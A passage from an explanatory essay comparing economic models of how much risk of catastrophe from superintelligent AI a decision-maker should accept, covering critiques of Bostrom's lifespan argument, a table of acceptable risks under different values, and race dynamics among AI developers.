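Other critics doubt the benefits. The simple calculation assumes everyone would get 1,400 years of life, but a treatment might reach only those who could pay or whom a ruler favoured. It also treats death as the worst result, although a cruel dictator with obedient AI could keep people alive in misery. And medical researchers might extend life with specialised AI that poses much less danger. Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing would justify a longer wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are without superintelligence.

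Bostrom remarks that x could stand for the expected share of people killed, which raises a further objection. A launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity and gave the survivors 1,400 years would then be as good as one with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Almost nobody would approve the first launch, yet anyone who cares about future generations should prefer it to the second, because the survivors could rebuild. Average lifespan evidently leaves out much of what people think is wrong with risking everyone's lives.

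### The same gamble with different values

The three analyses look much less opposed when their assumptions go into the same calculation. Consider a person with 40 years left, who values a year of life at six years' consumption and expects ordinary growth of 2 per cent. They care equally about all the years of their own life but not about future generations. Jones's formula gives the largest immediate risk of death they should accept in exchange for each of these benefits:

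| What success brings | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, 40 years of life | 32% | 5% |
| Infinite wealth, 40 years of life | Anything below 100% | 8% |
| 10% growth, 80 years of life | 76% | 53% |
| 10% growth, 1,400 years of life | Over 99% | 97% |

At a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk of catastrophe rises from 5 to 97 per cent even though the AI is equally dangerous. Jones accepts little risk when AI brings only wealth, while Bostrom accepts much more because he counts years of life, so the two results are compatible. With a realistic value of life, Growiec and Prettner also find an acceptable risk of about 5 per cent at the same risk aversion. The figures in the logarithmic column are less reliable because they depend on growth of 10 per cent continuing forever.

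If the person discounted the future, caring 1 per cent less about each successive year, the 97 per cent would fall to 72 per cent. Counting future generations would lower the figures much further, as long as waiting made AI safer.

Some of the disagreement arises because nobody knows whether superintelligence could keep people alive for 1,400 years, or whether a society that refused to build it now would get a safer chance later. But people who agreed on both points could still accept very different levels of risk.

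### Who takes the gamble

These calculations give the best choice for a planner who acts on everyone's behalf. In practice, a few companies and governments will decide. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the heads of AI companies are less averse to risk than most people, judging by their business careers. Even one such person could expose everyone to more risk. If nine developers would wait until the risk of catastrophe fell to 1 per cent but one other would launch at 20 per cent, everyone would face a 20 per cent risk.

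Competition can also make a cautious developer act like a reckless one. A company that expects its rival to launch at a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe may think it is protecting humanity by launching first at a 20 per cent risk, even if it would much rather everyone waited. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that the heads of several leading AI companies have put the risk of extinction at about 10 to 25 per cent while continuing to build. They may be continuing because they doubt that anyone else would stop, rather than because they think the gamble is worthwhile.

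Häggström fears that Bostrom's paper will encourage Dario Amodei of Anthropic to keep developing AI at full speed. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down suggests otherwise, though asking everyone to slow down is much easier than slowing down alone.

Faster safety research would make differences in values matter less. When the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, someone who cares only about the lifespans of people now alive would launch after nine years by Bostrom's formula, and someone who cares only about humanity's survival after 64. If research halved the risk every year, they would launch after about four and eight years respectively, and a gap of four years would be much easier for them to negotiate than one of 55.
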